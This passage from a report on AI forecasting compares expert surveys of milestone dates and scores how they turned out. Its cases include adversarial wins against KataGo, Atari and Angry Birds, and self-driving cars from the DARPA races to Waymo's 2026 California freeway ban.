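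Later respondents didn't think the new task was getting much closer. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's 2023 essay on these surveys, gives the median answers of people who were asked for dates. The 2016 median put an even chance of the task being feasible 8.5 years away, and the 2022 median put it ten years away, so the date slipped from 2024 to 2032. (The 17.6-year figure is longer partly because it includes people asked about fixed years, who tend to give later dates.) In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, the Go task was among the 33 of 39 tasks with an even chance of being feasible within ten years, though it was one of the last of them. Alexander listed it as not yet done in 2023.

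### Go programs that lose to amateurs

In 2022 researchers trained a program purely to exploit KataGo, a free Go program that plays well above the level of human champions. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program. It let KataGo surround a small group of its own stones, then gradually surrounded KataGo's ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the technique and in early 2023 won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

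AlphaGo never faced this attack, because DeepMind had retired it in 2017, but the trick worked on other strong programs too. AlphaGo did beat Lee in a normal match in 2016, so a forecast about winning such a match should still count as settled. But people often take "better than any human at Go" to mean that no human can find a way to win, and KataGo did not meet that standard. A resolution criterion for this stronger claim would have to give challengers months to study the program and practise against it, whereas Lee had five games against a version he had never played before.

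The attack also strengthens the case for asking about sample efficiency. KataGo had played many millions of games against itself and still misjudged a danger that a person can see once someone points it out. Even after huge amounts of practice, a program can be weak in positions that rarely come up in its own games.

### Four surveys with different methods

The same research team repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023, and Zhang and colleagues ran a similar one in 2019. All four surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI venues, but they differed in other ways that affect the forecast dates.

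| Survey | People asked | Replies | The task had to be | Years named in the fixed-years version | Group forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors, two conferences | 352 | Feasible | 10, 20, 50 | Average of individual curves |
| 2019 | 2,652 authors, two conferences | 524, of which 296 usable | Achieved and made public | 1, 5, 10 | Curve with the median shape and scale |
| 2022 | Half the authors, two conferences | 738 | Feasible | 10, 20, 50 | Average of individual curves |
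| 2023 | Authors from six venues | 2,778 | Feasible | 10, 20, 50 | Average of individual curves |

To keep the surveys short, the surveyors asked each person about only a few tasks. Each task got between 24 and 52 forecasts in 2016, about 37 in 2019, and about 250 in 2023, when the sample was larger.

The published comparisons seem to conflict, but much of the conflict probably comes from how the surveyors combined the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of 18 task dates were earlier in 2019 than in 2016, while Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 were later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016. Taken at face value, these results would mean that researchers became more optimistic by 2019 and then much less so by 2022, even though language models improved enormously during that time.

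The surveyors fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. The curve has two parameters, shape and scale, and their product is the average wait. For the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the surveyors averaged these curves. Zhang and colleagues instead drew a single curve from the median shape and the median scale. They cited evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and reduces the influence of extreme answers, and they reanalysed the 2016 data the same way.

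Taking the median of each parameter separately can produce a forecast that most of the group would reject. Suppose three people's curves have shape 10 and scale 1, shape 1 and scale 10, and shape 6 and scale 6. Their average waits, shape times scale, are 10, 10 and 36 years. The median shape and median scale are both 6, so the group's average wait is 36 years, even though two of the three people expect to wait 10.

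Zhang and colleagues also report dates calculated by averaging the curves. By that method, only 7 of the 18 dates were earlier in the 2019 survey than in the 2016 survey, and 11 were later. The forecast for assembling any LEGO set, for example, moved from 2035 to 2028 by the median-parameter method, but from 2024 to 2026 by averaging. The choice of method changed the 2016 dates much more than the 2019 dates, so it changed which survey looked more optimistic.

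The two sets of 18 tasks also seem to differ. Grace and colleagues don't list theirs, but the report on the 2016 survey charted 18 of the 32 tasks. If Grace and colleagues compared those 18, the two sets share only 14 tasks. The 2019 survey left out Go, StarCraft, poker and a five-kilometre race between a robot and human runners.

Changes in the questions could have moved the dates in either direction. Achieving something publicly takes at least as long as making it feasible, so Zhang and colleagues argued that an earlier date in 2019 must mean that beliefs had changed. That would follow if the same people had answered in the same way both times, but the respondents were mostly different, and half of them were now thinking about one, five and ten years instead of ten, twenty and fifty. Some tasks had also changed. The 2019 LEGO robot could use specialised hardware, which makes the task easier,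 and the history essay was now a ten-page college paper instead of a high-school one.

The samples were also small. Zhang and colleagues tested each task separately and found a statistically significant change for only three, and on only one of the two statistical tests. The few researchers who had answered the same task questions in both years predicted, if anything, longer waits in 2019.

### Near tasks slipped and distant ones came closer

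Some changes in the forecasts appear whichever method the surveyors used. In 2016, researchers expected three tasks to take especially long: proving theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition for students, and writing a bestselling novel. When the curves are averaged, the forecast dates for all three were more than ten years earlier in 2019 than in 2016. In the median answers that Alexander lists, they were 14 to 29 years earlier in 2022 than in 2016.

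In Alexander's tables, 27 of the 32 tasks had later forecast dates in 2022 than in 2016. Of the 18 tasks charted in the 2016 report, 15 had later dates and the three distant ones had earlier dates, the same split that Grace and colleagues found.

Alexander suggests that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, without working out a date. If they all did that, every date would move six years later between surveys taken six years apart. If they were forecasting a fixed date and nothing had changed their minds, no date would move. The median slip was three years, halfway between the two. Some of that slip could reflect real disappointment, for example with robots that still couldn't fold laundry. But researchers also gave later dates for answering factual questions and writing essays, where progress had been fast.

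The shift between 2022 and 2023 is easier to interpret, because most of the questions were identical and only fourteen months had passed. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT during that time. Grace and colleagues found that 21 of 32 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later. On average, the 32 dates moved one year earlier, whereas they would have moved about seven months later if the previous pattern had continued.

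The 2023 survey included people from four more publication venues, but this probably had little effect on the forecasts. On all but two of the 32 tasks, people who had published at the two original conferences gave dates within a year of those given by people from the added venues. Among respondents who were asked for dates, the expected wait was significantly shorter in 2023 for seven of the 32 tasks, compared with the one or two that chance alone would produce. Five of the seven involved language or speech. The largest drop was for writing a bestselling novel, which AI Impacts put at about 2030, less than half as far away as in 2022.

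The 2023 survey included seven new tasks. One concerned a long-unsolved mathematics problem, and others were practical jobs such as building a website that takes payments, wiring a new house and fine-tuning a language model. To test the latest systems, researchers needed harder or more specific questions than those of 2016, just as they had needed a new question about Go.

### Poker and Atari

By January 2022, according to Zhang and colleagues, AI developers had achieved two of the tasks from the earlier surveys. In July 2019, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, a program that had beaten top players at Texas hold 'em poker. In March 2020, DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on Atari video games. The table shows the year in which each forecast probability reached 50%. The median answers come from the half of respondents who were asked for dates.

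| Task | Survey | Median answer | Average of curves | Median shape and scale | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | July 2019 |
| Atari | 2016 | 2026 | 2025 | 2033 | March 2020 |
| Atari | 2019 | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | March 2020 |

The 2016 forecast for poker was good by any of the three methods, and at worst about two years late. The Atari forecast was five years late if the curves are averaged and more than thirteen years late if the medians are combined, though both figures come from the same answers. Anyone scoring a group's forecast therefore has to choose the method before seeing the outcome. Otherwise, they could pick whichever one supports their view of the experts.

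The 2019 respondents did better on Atari, but they were answering only five or six months before DeepMind announced its result. The half who were asked about fixed years gave a median probability of 10% that the milestone would be reached within one year. Many presumably didn't know how close DeepMind was. The same thing had happened with AlphaGo, when DeepMind kept its win over Fan Hui secret for months.

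These two cases don't show that researchers generally expect progress too late, because the first tasks completed tend to be ones that went faster than expected, while the slow ones are still open. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared totals, using the 2016 forecasts to simulate 10,000 times which tasks would be done by January 2022. The simulations averaged 3.92 completed tasks, with a 95% range of one to seven, and two were actually completed. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65 by the same date, and one was completed. Researchers had therefore expected slightly more progress than occurred, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

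Even the Atari result is open to dispute. In 2023, three years after Agent57, Alexander listed the task as not done. The survey question was about "all Atari games", while DeepMind tested Agent57 on a standard set of 57. Alexander also describes the task as beating the best human players, although the survey asked only about professional game testers. On either stricter reading, the 2016 forecast of 2025 or 2026 hadn't yet been tested.

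### Scoring the 2016 survey

In February 2023 a researcher graded the 2016 forecasts for all 32 tasks. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it in less than a year, so the grader compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what labs had publicly done by 6.5 years after it. The grader judged that 10 tasks had been feasible by the 5.5-year mark and estimated that the surveyed researchers had expected about nine.

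The grader then calculated a Brier score for the median answers and for imaginary groups who expected every task to take either more time or less.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| The researchers' answers | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |

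The researchers' score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 after a reader persuaded the grader that no program had beaten the very best StarCraft players and that chatbots could already explain their moves in games. Some of the grading was informal. The evidence for the second point included a game of Scrabble in which ChatGPT explained its moves, although the survey question covered any computer game that a machine can play well.

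These scores suggest that the researchers had the overall pace about right, but they are weaker evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that the grader judged feasible, would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known that share in 2016. The grader shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks once and got 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the researchers' ordering helped less than that single shuffle implies.

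The score also depends on how one disputed task is graded. The grader had decided that no AI could yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks, but was later persuaded that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could. Bing came out too late to count, but including it would have worsened the researchers' score to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to everything.

The jump is that large because the grader used the lower of two answers for any date between them. The researchers had given the essay a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within seven, so their forecast for 5.5 years counted as 10%. A straight line between the two answers gives 38%, which is a much smaller mistake if the essay counts as done. Treating all 32 tasks this way gives a score of about 0.22 with or without the essay. The researchers therefore still did slightly better than 50% guesses, but the exact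 margin means little.

Alexander's grading of the same survey was also favourable. By his count, the researchers were too early on six tasks and too late on six, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. But his tables have a similar problem with judgement calls. One lists transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from a new angle as done, and the next lists both as not done.

### Angry Birds and the effect of effort

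Angry Birds was the only milestone whose outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range. In this video game, players use a catapult to knock down structures made of blocks, and the milestone was to play new levels better than the best humans. The 2016 respondents expected this sooner than any of the other 31 tasks, giving it an even chance within three years. In 2019, the median respondent among those asked about fixed years gave a 50% chance that someone would publicly achieve it within one year and a 90% chance within five. In 2022, the median predicted date was two years away. Alexander listed it as still not done in 2023.

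Researchers had some reason for confidence. Angry Birds has simple controls and a clear score, which normally suits programs that learn by trial and error. It also has an annual competition for programs, but Zhang and colleagues note that academic labs, which have much less computing power than the big companies, had won it in most years. They suggest that the task may have been feasible all along and that no large lab had put in the effort.

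They also report that the competition's organisers had a different explanation, suspecting that the methods behind other recent successes were poorly suited to the game. Only a serious attempt could show who is right. Until someone makes one, nobody can fairly call the 2016 forecast wrong, because it was only about feasibility.

The 2019 forecast is easier to score because it was about what someone would do in public, but this meant it depended on labs' interests as well as their abilities. If a well-funded team would have had a 90% chance of succeeding within five years, and there was a one-in-three chance that such a team would try, the right forecast would have been about 30%. The median answer of 90% looks like an estimate that assumed somebody would try.

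DeepMind had made its name with a program that learned to play Atari games, and other researchers used those games as a standard test, so DeepMind had good reason to keep working until its programs mastered them. Go had attracted the same kind of investment. Go with limited training is closer to Angry Birds, because a company that has already beaten the world champion gains much less publicity from doing it again with fewer practice games.

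The person who graded the 2016 survey made a rough guess about four milestones: playing Angry Birds, folding laundry, playing Atari after twenty minutes of practice, and playing Go with limited training. If the top labs had set out to reach these in early 2022, the grader put the chance that they would have reached two of them within a year at 40% to 50%, but gave this figure little weight.

### Future dates for tasks already done

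Alexander was impressed by the 2016 respondents' forecasts but dismayed by those from 2022. Three years after the poker program Pluribus, the 2022 respondents predicted that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. They also predicted 2025 for two tasks that he thinks AI first did in 2021: sorting images of unfamiliar objects into groups, and writing simple Python programs. By his count, AI systems had done nine of the 32 tasks by the time he wrote, all earlier than the 2022 respondents had expected.

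Grace and colleagues deliberately kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought someone had already done it, so that they could compare answers over time. This may have misled respondents, because someone who is asked how many years it will be until a task is feasible may reasonably assume that it isn't feasible yet. A few respondents answered zero, but others may have thought that they had misunderstood the question, or that it demanded more than Pluribus had done.

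Alexander tested this explanation with five tasks that he credits ChatGPT with completing. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed. Nobody had done these tasks when the survey went out, so the questions were not misleading, but the median forecasts still put them four to ten years away. This is good evidence that the 2022 respondents underestimated language models, and that confusion over finished tasks wasn't the whole problem.

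The test still depends on generous grading. One of the five tasks was to learn to sort very long lists of numbers. A member of the survey team argued that language models shouldn't count for this task or the Python task, because the questions required the system to work out how to do them from limited information. Another task was to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert on the subject. A respondent who read those conditions strictly could have seen ChatGPT and still given a date several years away.

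Ignorance of other people's specialities probably contributed too. The surveyors assigned tasks at random, so someone who worked on robot arms might get the poker question without ever having heard of Pluribus. This would also help explain why the 2022 respondents ranked the tasks so poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks and the actual order.

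The 2016 group's success may have owed something to luck, and the 2022 group was not necessarily less skilled. In both years, respondents estimated that easy-sounding tasks were a few years away and moderately difficult ones five to ten years away. Those estimates happened to fit 2016, when the big advances in language models were about six years off, but by 2022 they were far too long.

The published group dates can't show how many respondents thought a task was already done. A gamma curve starts at zero years and gives no probability to the past, so the combined date always falls after the survey, even if a large minority of respondents know that someone has already done the task. Surveyors could avoid this by first asking each person whether anyone has done the task, then asking for a date only if the answer is no.

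## Self-driving from desert races to paid rides, 2004 to 2026

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which jobs computers were likely to take over. They used driving as an example of work that would be hard to automate. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to make sense of moving cars, traffic lights, shopfronts and perhaps a police officer waving. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering a set of rules that would reproduce the driver's behavior.

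Dreyfus had argued much the same about chess. Levy and Murnane gave no date and didn't claim that a computer would never drive, but they doubted whether programmers could find a way. Their argument had the same gap as Dreyfus's, because a program might learn to drive from examples without anyone finding the rules.

### The DARPA races

In March of the same year, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and DARPA hoped that a prize would attract people who had never worked on the problem. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), the prize was $1 million for the team whose vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, in under ten hours and with no human control.

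Fifteen vehicles qualified and none finished. The best covered 7.4 miles, about 5% of the course, before it left the road on a mountain bend and got stuck on a bank of earth. A rock the size of a football stopped another. One halted on a hill because it didn't apply enough throttle, and one kept backing away from bushes beside the road.

Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, according to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006). The course had more than fifty sharp turns, several tunnels and a steep, narrow descent beside a sheer drop. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won, averaging 19.1 miles an hour. The fifth finisher averaged 10.2, took almost thirteen hours and missed the time limit. Of the 23 starters, 21 went further than the 2004 leader had.

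The desert races tested whether a vehicle could follow a given route at speed without hitting anything. In 2005 DARPA set a speed for each stretch and gave teams the exact route two hours before the start. It released the vehicles five minutes apart, and a crew followed each one with a remote stop switch. The vehicles rarely had to predict what another driver would do, which Levy and Murnane had considered a very hard part of driving.

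DARPA's Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. The cars had to merge, overtake, park and take turns at junctions over about 60 miles of streets on a disused air base in Victorville, California. DARPA says this was the first time driverless vehicles had dealt with both manned and unmanned traffic in an urban environment. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 officials judged the driving against the California driver handbook. Of the 89 teams that applied, 11 reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon University's car, Boss, came first in just over four hours, according to DARPA.

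This was strong evidence that programmers could make a car handle traffic, but much weaker evidence that it could handle ordinary streets. The base was closed to the public, so the cars met no children, cyclists or drunk drivers. The six finishers also drove only about 360 miles between them, too few to show whether they were anywhere near as safe as people. In the cities where the self-driving company Waymo now operates, human drivers are in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles.

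### The dates people gave

Google started a self-driving project, later renamed Waymo, in January 2009. Over the next decade many people predicted when self-driving cars would arrive, but some meant when they would be feasible, some when they would be achieved and some when they would be deployed. The table shows which stage each forecast refers to. It includes two forecasts by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, who published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018.

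| Speaker | Made in | Claim | Stage | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors (GM) | 1939 | Autonomous cars by 1960 | Deployed | Not met |
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Achieved | About two years late, counting Waymo's 2019 rides with nobody at the wheel |
| Expert members of the IEEE, an engineering society | 2012 | Up to 75% of vehicles on the road autonomous by 2040 | Deployed | Not yet due |
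| Audi | By 2017 | Fully autonomous car by 2017 | Achieved | Not met |
| Ford | 2016 | Fully autonomous car, built in volume for ride services, in 2021 | Deployed | Not met |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Deployed | Not met |
| AI researchers | 2016 | 50% chance by 2027 that machines can do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | Feasible | Not yet due |
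| Brooks | 2018 | No driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Achieved | Wrong by eight years, or still open, depending on the reading |
| Brooks | 2018 | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Deployed | Still open |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | A million autonomous Tesla taxis by the end of 2020 | Deployed | None by that date |
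| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2025 | 500 taxis in Austin by the end of 2025 | Deployed | Cut within weeks to about 60 |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) includes the promises by GM and Audi, and Tesla's from 2019. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee had agreed to eat every autonomous Tesla taxi on the road at the end of 2020. In 2017 Brooks had also copied a list of industry leaders' forecasts from a website. By January 2022, 17 of the 23 forecast dates had passed, and he judged that none of the forecasts had come true. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) checked a version of the list with 20 forecasts, 18 of which were due, and again found that none had come true.

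Brooks drew up the list before most of the outcomes were known, so he can't have chosen forecasts for having failed. But the people on it were trying to sell cars and impress investors, so their record is better evidence about company promises than about what engineers privately expected.

The stages also explain why some of these forecasts missed by much more than others. Brin's forecast required only a small service somewhere, which arrived about two years late. Zimmer's forecast for the same period required a working service, enough cars to carry most of Lyft's passengers, and permission to run them in most of Lyft's cities. Even if the first driverless ride had come when Brin expected, Zimmer would still have been wrong by a wide margin.

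The AI researchers had less to gain from predicting an early date. Those surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck driving than those surveyed in 2016, even though Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver. Forecasts for many near-term tasks moved later in those surveys, so the delay may have little to do with trucks.

The truck forecast is about feasibility, so it requires machines to be cheaper than people but doesn't require freight companies to have replaced anyone. A single outcome also can't prove a 50% forecast wrong. If 2027 passes without such a machine, the researchers' Brier score will worsen a little, but much less than that of someone who had said it was certain.

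### Why the dates slipped

Unusual situations were a large part of the problem because each is rare and different from the others. A car may handle almost every street correctly and still need years of work on the rest. Brooks describes one such situation outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet on a steep, narrow hill. An empty Waymo came down and tried to squeeze past, apparently without detecting the load sticking out. Brooks walked straight at the car to make it back up, and it tried to pass twice more before it turned round. He thinks any human driver would have understood that the truck would not move and found another route.

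Companies handle many of these situations with remote human help. When a Waymo car needs guidance, it can send camera images to a person, who answers a question or tells it where to go but doesn't steer. This let companies offer driverless service before the cars were fully independent, but it also created new ways to fail. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requests arrived together that cars blocked roads while they waited for answers.

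Brooks says that the companies don't publish how often their cars ask for help, and that people believe it happens every few miles. If it were every five miles, Waymo's recent pace of about four million miles a week would produce roughly 80 requests a minute. At half a minute each, about forty people could answer them. That is a small expense for a fleet of thousands of cars, so remote help need not make the business unviable on an average day. But requests bunch together in emergencies, when a city most needs its roads clear.

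Cost also slowed the spread of driverless taxis. They should be cheaper to run without a driver's wages, but a company has to pay for sensors, mapping, remote staff, cleaning and recovery long before it has many passengers. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 to close doors that passengers have left open. It raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities in 2025, when its revenue was running at about $350 million a year. The three companies that have run taxis in the US with no employee in the car all had a very large owner: Google's parent Alphabet for Waymo, Amazon for Zoox and GM for Cruise.

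Waymo expands city by city, whereas forecasters who thought of self-driving as software may have expected it to reach every car at once. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company begins with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads. Waymo started serving the Las Vegas airport in October 2026 from a service area of 24 square miles. The same month it added nearly 250 square miles across five other areas. Its main cities get little or no snow, so its record there is weak evidence of how it would perform in Boston or Minneapolis.

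Regulators can also stop a service that already works most of the time. Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and according to Brooks the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. GM suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. Tesla planned to expand to six more metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 but opened in none. Brooks says it apparently couldn't get permits, even for cars with an employee on board.

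### Brooks's own predictions

Most of Brooks's 2018 predictions gave a date before which something would not happen. Such a forecast is right whether the event comes later or never comes. He predicted that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that no profitable car park where cars park themselves would open before 2023. Both predictions were right, but in 2022 Brooks asked whether he deserved credit for them, since nobody had been working on either idea. He had expected these shortcuts to come first, but companies had instead tried to build cars that needed no special roads.

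He also predicted that taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off would not arrive before 2032. This is a harder test, because several companies were working on such a service. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he didn't mark his prediction as wrong, pointing out that there were "humans in the loop" and that this was not what everyone had been expecting.

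One objection is that Brooks reads his criteria too strictly. His 2018 entry says "driverless", and a taxi whose helper sits in an office has no driver. Waymo says that remote staff only give its cars extra information, and that an independent audit found the system autonomous by industry standards. Brooks's own definition also weakens his case. He writes that "self-driving" originally meant a car with no driver on board and no remote driver "offering control inputs", and he accepts that Waymo's helpers give high-level instructions and don't drive the cars.

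Brooks replies that the companies promised more than this. They promised level 4 on the scale engineers use to grade automation, meaning a car that should never need a human to take over within its permitted area and conditions. A car that calls for help when it is stuck falls somewhat short of that. Brooks therefore has good reason to say that the companies haven't delivered what they promised, but this only weakly justifies leaving his own prediction open, because he didn't write that requirement into it.

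Brooks has a stronger defence, which he raises mostly as a customer's complaint. His prediction required "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations, and Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house. By that wording, the prediction may still be open. But people in 2018 were arguing about whether a car could cross a city without a driver, and few of them would have cared whether the passenger had to walk the last fifty yards. On that question, Brooks's predicted date was about eight years too late.

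His other prediction in the table, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, has held up much better. In January 2026 he counted five cities with Waymo and five more that it had promised for that year. Waymo had passed that total by November, when it was running in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It would still need to grow very fast in 2027 to prove him wrong. The count also depends on whether it covers cities or metropolitan areas, because metropolitan Phoenix alone includes several of the 100 biggest cities, among them Mesa and Chandler.

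### How many miles a safety claim needs

Many forecasts assume that self-driving cars will spread once they are as safe as people. Checking that takes a surprising amount of driving, because deaths are rare. Suppose human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile. The chance that an equally dangerous fleet drives *n* miles without a death is about

e^(−*rn*)

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than people, *n* must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%. That happens when *rn* = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3, so *n* is about 3/*r*. In the US *r* is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from a study by the RAND Corporation. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover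 that distance.

After one death, the same test needs about 435 million miles, and after two, about 580 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough to prove the cars safe enough for release. Regulators let companies start small on other evidence, and paid rides then provided most of the miles. A forecaster who expected regulators to wait for proof from test driving would have put driverless taxis decades away.

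Waymo's fleet had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, it covers RAND's 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. Human drivers at the national rate would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles, with about a 5% chance of causing none.

This doesn't mean that Waymo has passed the test. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately in its cities, so it groups them with serious injuries. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for a fleet that drives mainly on city streets, and a death would count even if another driver was entirely to blame.

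Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles involved in them. Waymo gives the example of two people who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a count of every crash involving a driverless car with the number of human crashes per mile therefore makes the driverless car look twice as dangerous as it is. The national death rate has a similar problem, because it counts each death once but includes the miles driven by every vehicle.

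### Waymo's safety record

Injuries are common enough to compare Waymo with human drivers. Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes that injured someone. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more over the same distance, which makes its own rate 82% lower. Its cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers, a rate 95% lower. Waymo's totals include crashes that were not its cars' fault.

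Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the government requires and methods that have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, which makes its own rate look better by comparison. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

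An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in July 2026 found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates over about 50 million miles as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

The results for individual cities are harder to reconcile. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Waymo's own analysis, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, with 90% fewer injury crashes. The institute seems to have also counted milder crashes, since its rate for Waymo is about twice the company's injury rate. Waymo also adjusts the human figure to match the neighbourhoods where its cars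 drive most, and its human injury rate for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix. Both analyses find that Waymo crashes less than people do, but the size of the gap in each city evidently depends a good deal on how the comparison is made.

### Growth and the freeway ban

eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo's weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and calculated that they would probably reach a million by early 2026 if the rate continued. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Rides had been doubling about every five months, but the next doubling took up to nineteen.

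Extending the trend had worked well for chess ratings, where faster computers kept producing stronger play. For Waymo, each doubling of rides requires twice as many cars, depots and staff, and usually permission to operate in more places. A forecaster could have seen that doubling would be harder from 250,000 rides than from 10,000, but not how much harder.

Waymo's service still accounts for only a tiny share of American driving, roughly one mile in 16,000. At its recent pace, it covers about 200 million miles a year in its five largest areas, while Americans drive about 3.2 trillion. The IEEE members forecast a share of vehicles, not miles, but on either measure, reaching 75% by 2040 would require the share to double more than thirteen times in about thirteen years.

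Waymo was slower to move onto freeways, and it has now had to stop driving on them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

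Paoletto describes two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department said cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that the construction site incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, and Potter notes that this was the second halt in California that year. At the end of November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day and did not yet have a fix for one of them.

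The ban is consistent with the safety figures, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles. But the ban shows why a good record on city streets isn't enough to predict when cars will drive themselves everywhere. It also matters for the truck forecast, because long-distance trucks spend most of their time on freeways, and a truck that misreads a construction zone at full speed could do far more damage than a taxi.

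### Which claims have come true

Members of the public can now ride across a major US city with nobody at the wheel, so a forecast of that has clearly come true. A forecast that the car would need no human help has not yet come true, and outsiders would struggle to tell when it does because companies don't publish how often people step in. The criterion for resolving that second forecast would have to set a maximum rate of remote help and require the company to report its rate.

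When GM promised autonomous cars in 1939, and even when car companies named dates in the 2010s, people generally imagined a family car that would take its owner wherever they wanted. Brooks points out that "self-driving car" now usually means a taxi service in a limited area. The usual meaning became easier to satisfy while companies were still missing their dates, unlike in Go, where critics could accuse sceptics of making the task harder after a machine had succeeded. Scoring a 2016 forecast by today's meaning could therefore make it look more accurate than it was.

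Small changes in a forecast's wording also affect whether Tesla's service fulfills it. At the end of 2025, Tesla's paying customers in Austin rode with an empty driver's seat and an employee in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. These rides would satisfy a forecast about rides with nobody in the driver's seat, but not one about rides with no staff in the car.

Self-driving forecasts also need a rule for how to count a service that later stops. Cruise's taxis counted as a driverless service in San Francisco until GM withdrew them, and Waymo's freeway rides ran in five areas until November 2026. Both would count as successes if the question resolved on the first public ride, but they might not if it required a year of continuous service in the same place.

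## Forecasts of language-model benchmarks, 2021 to 2026

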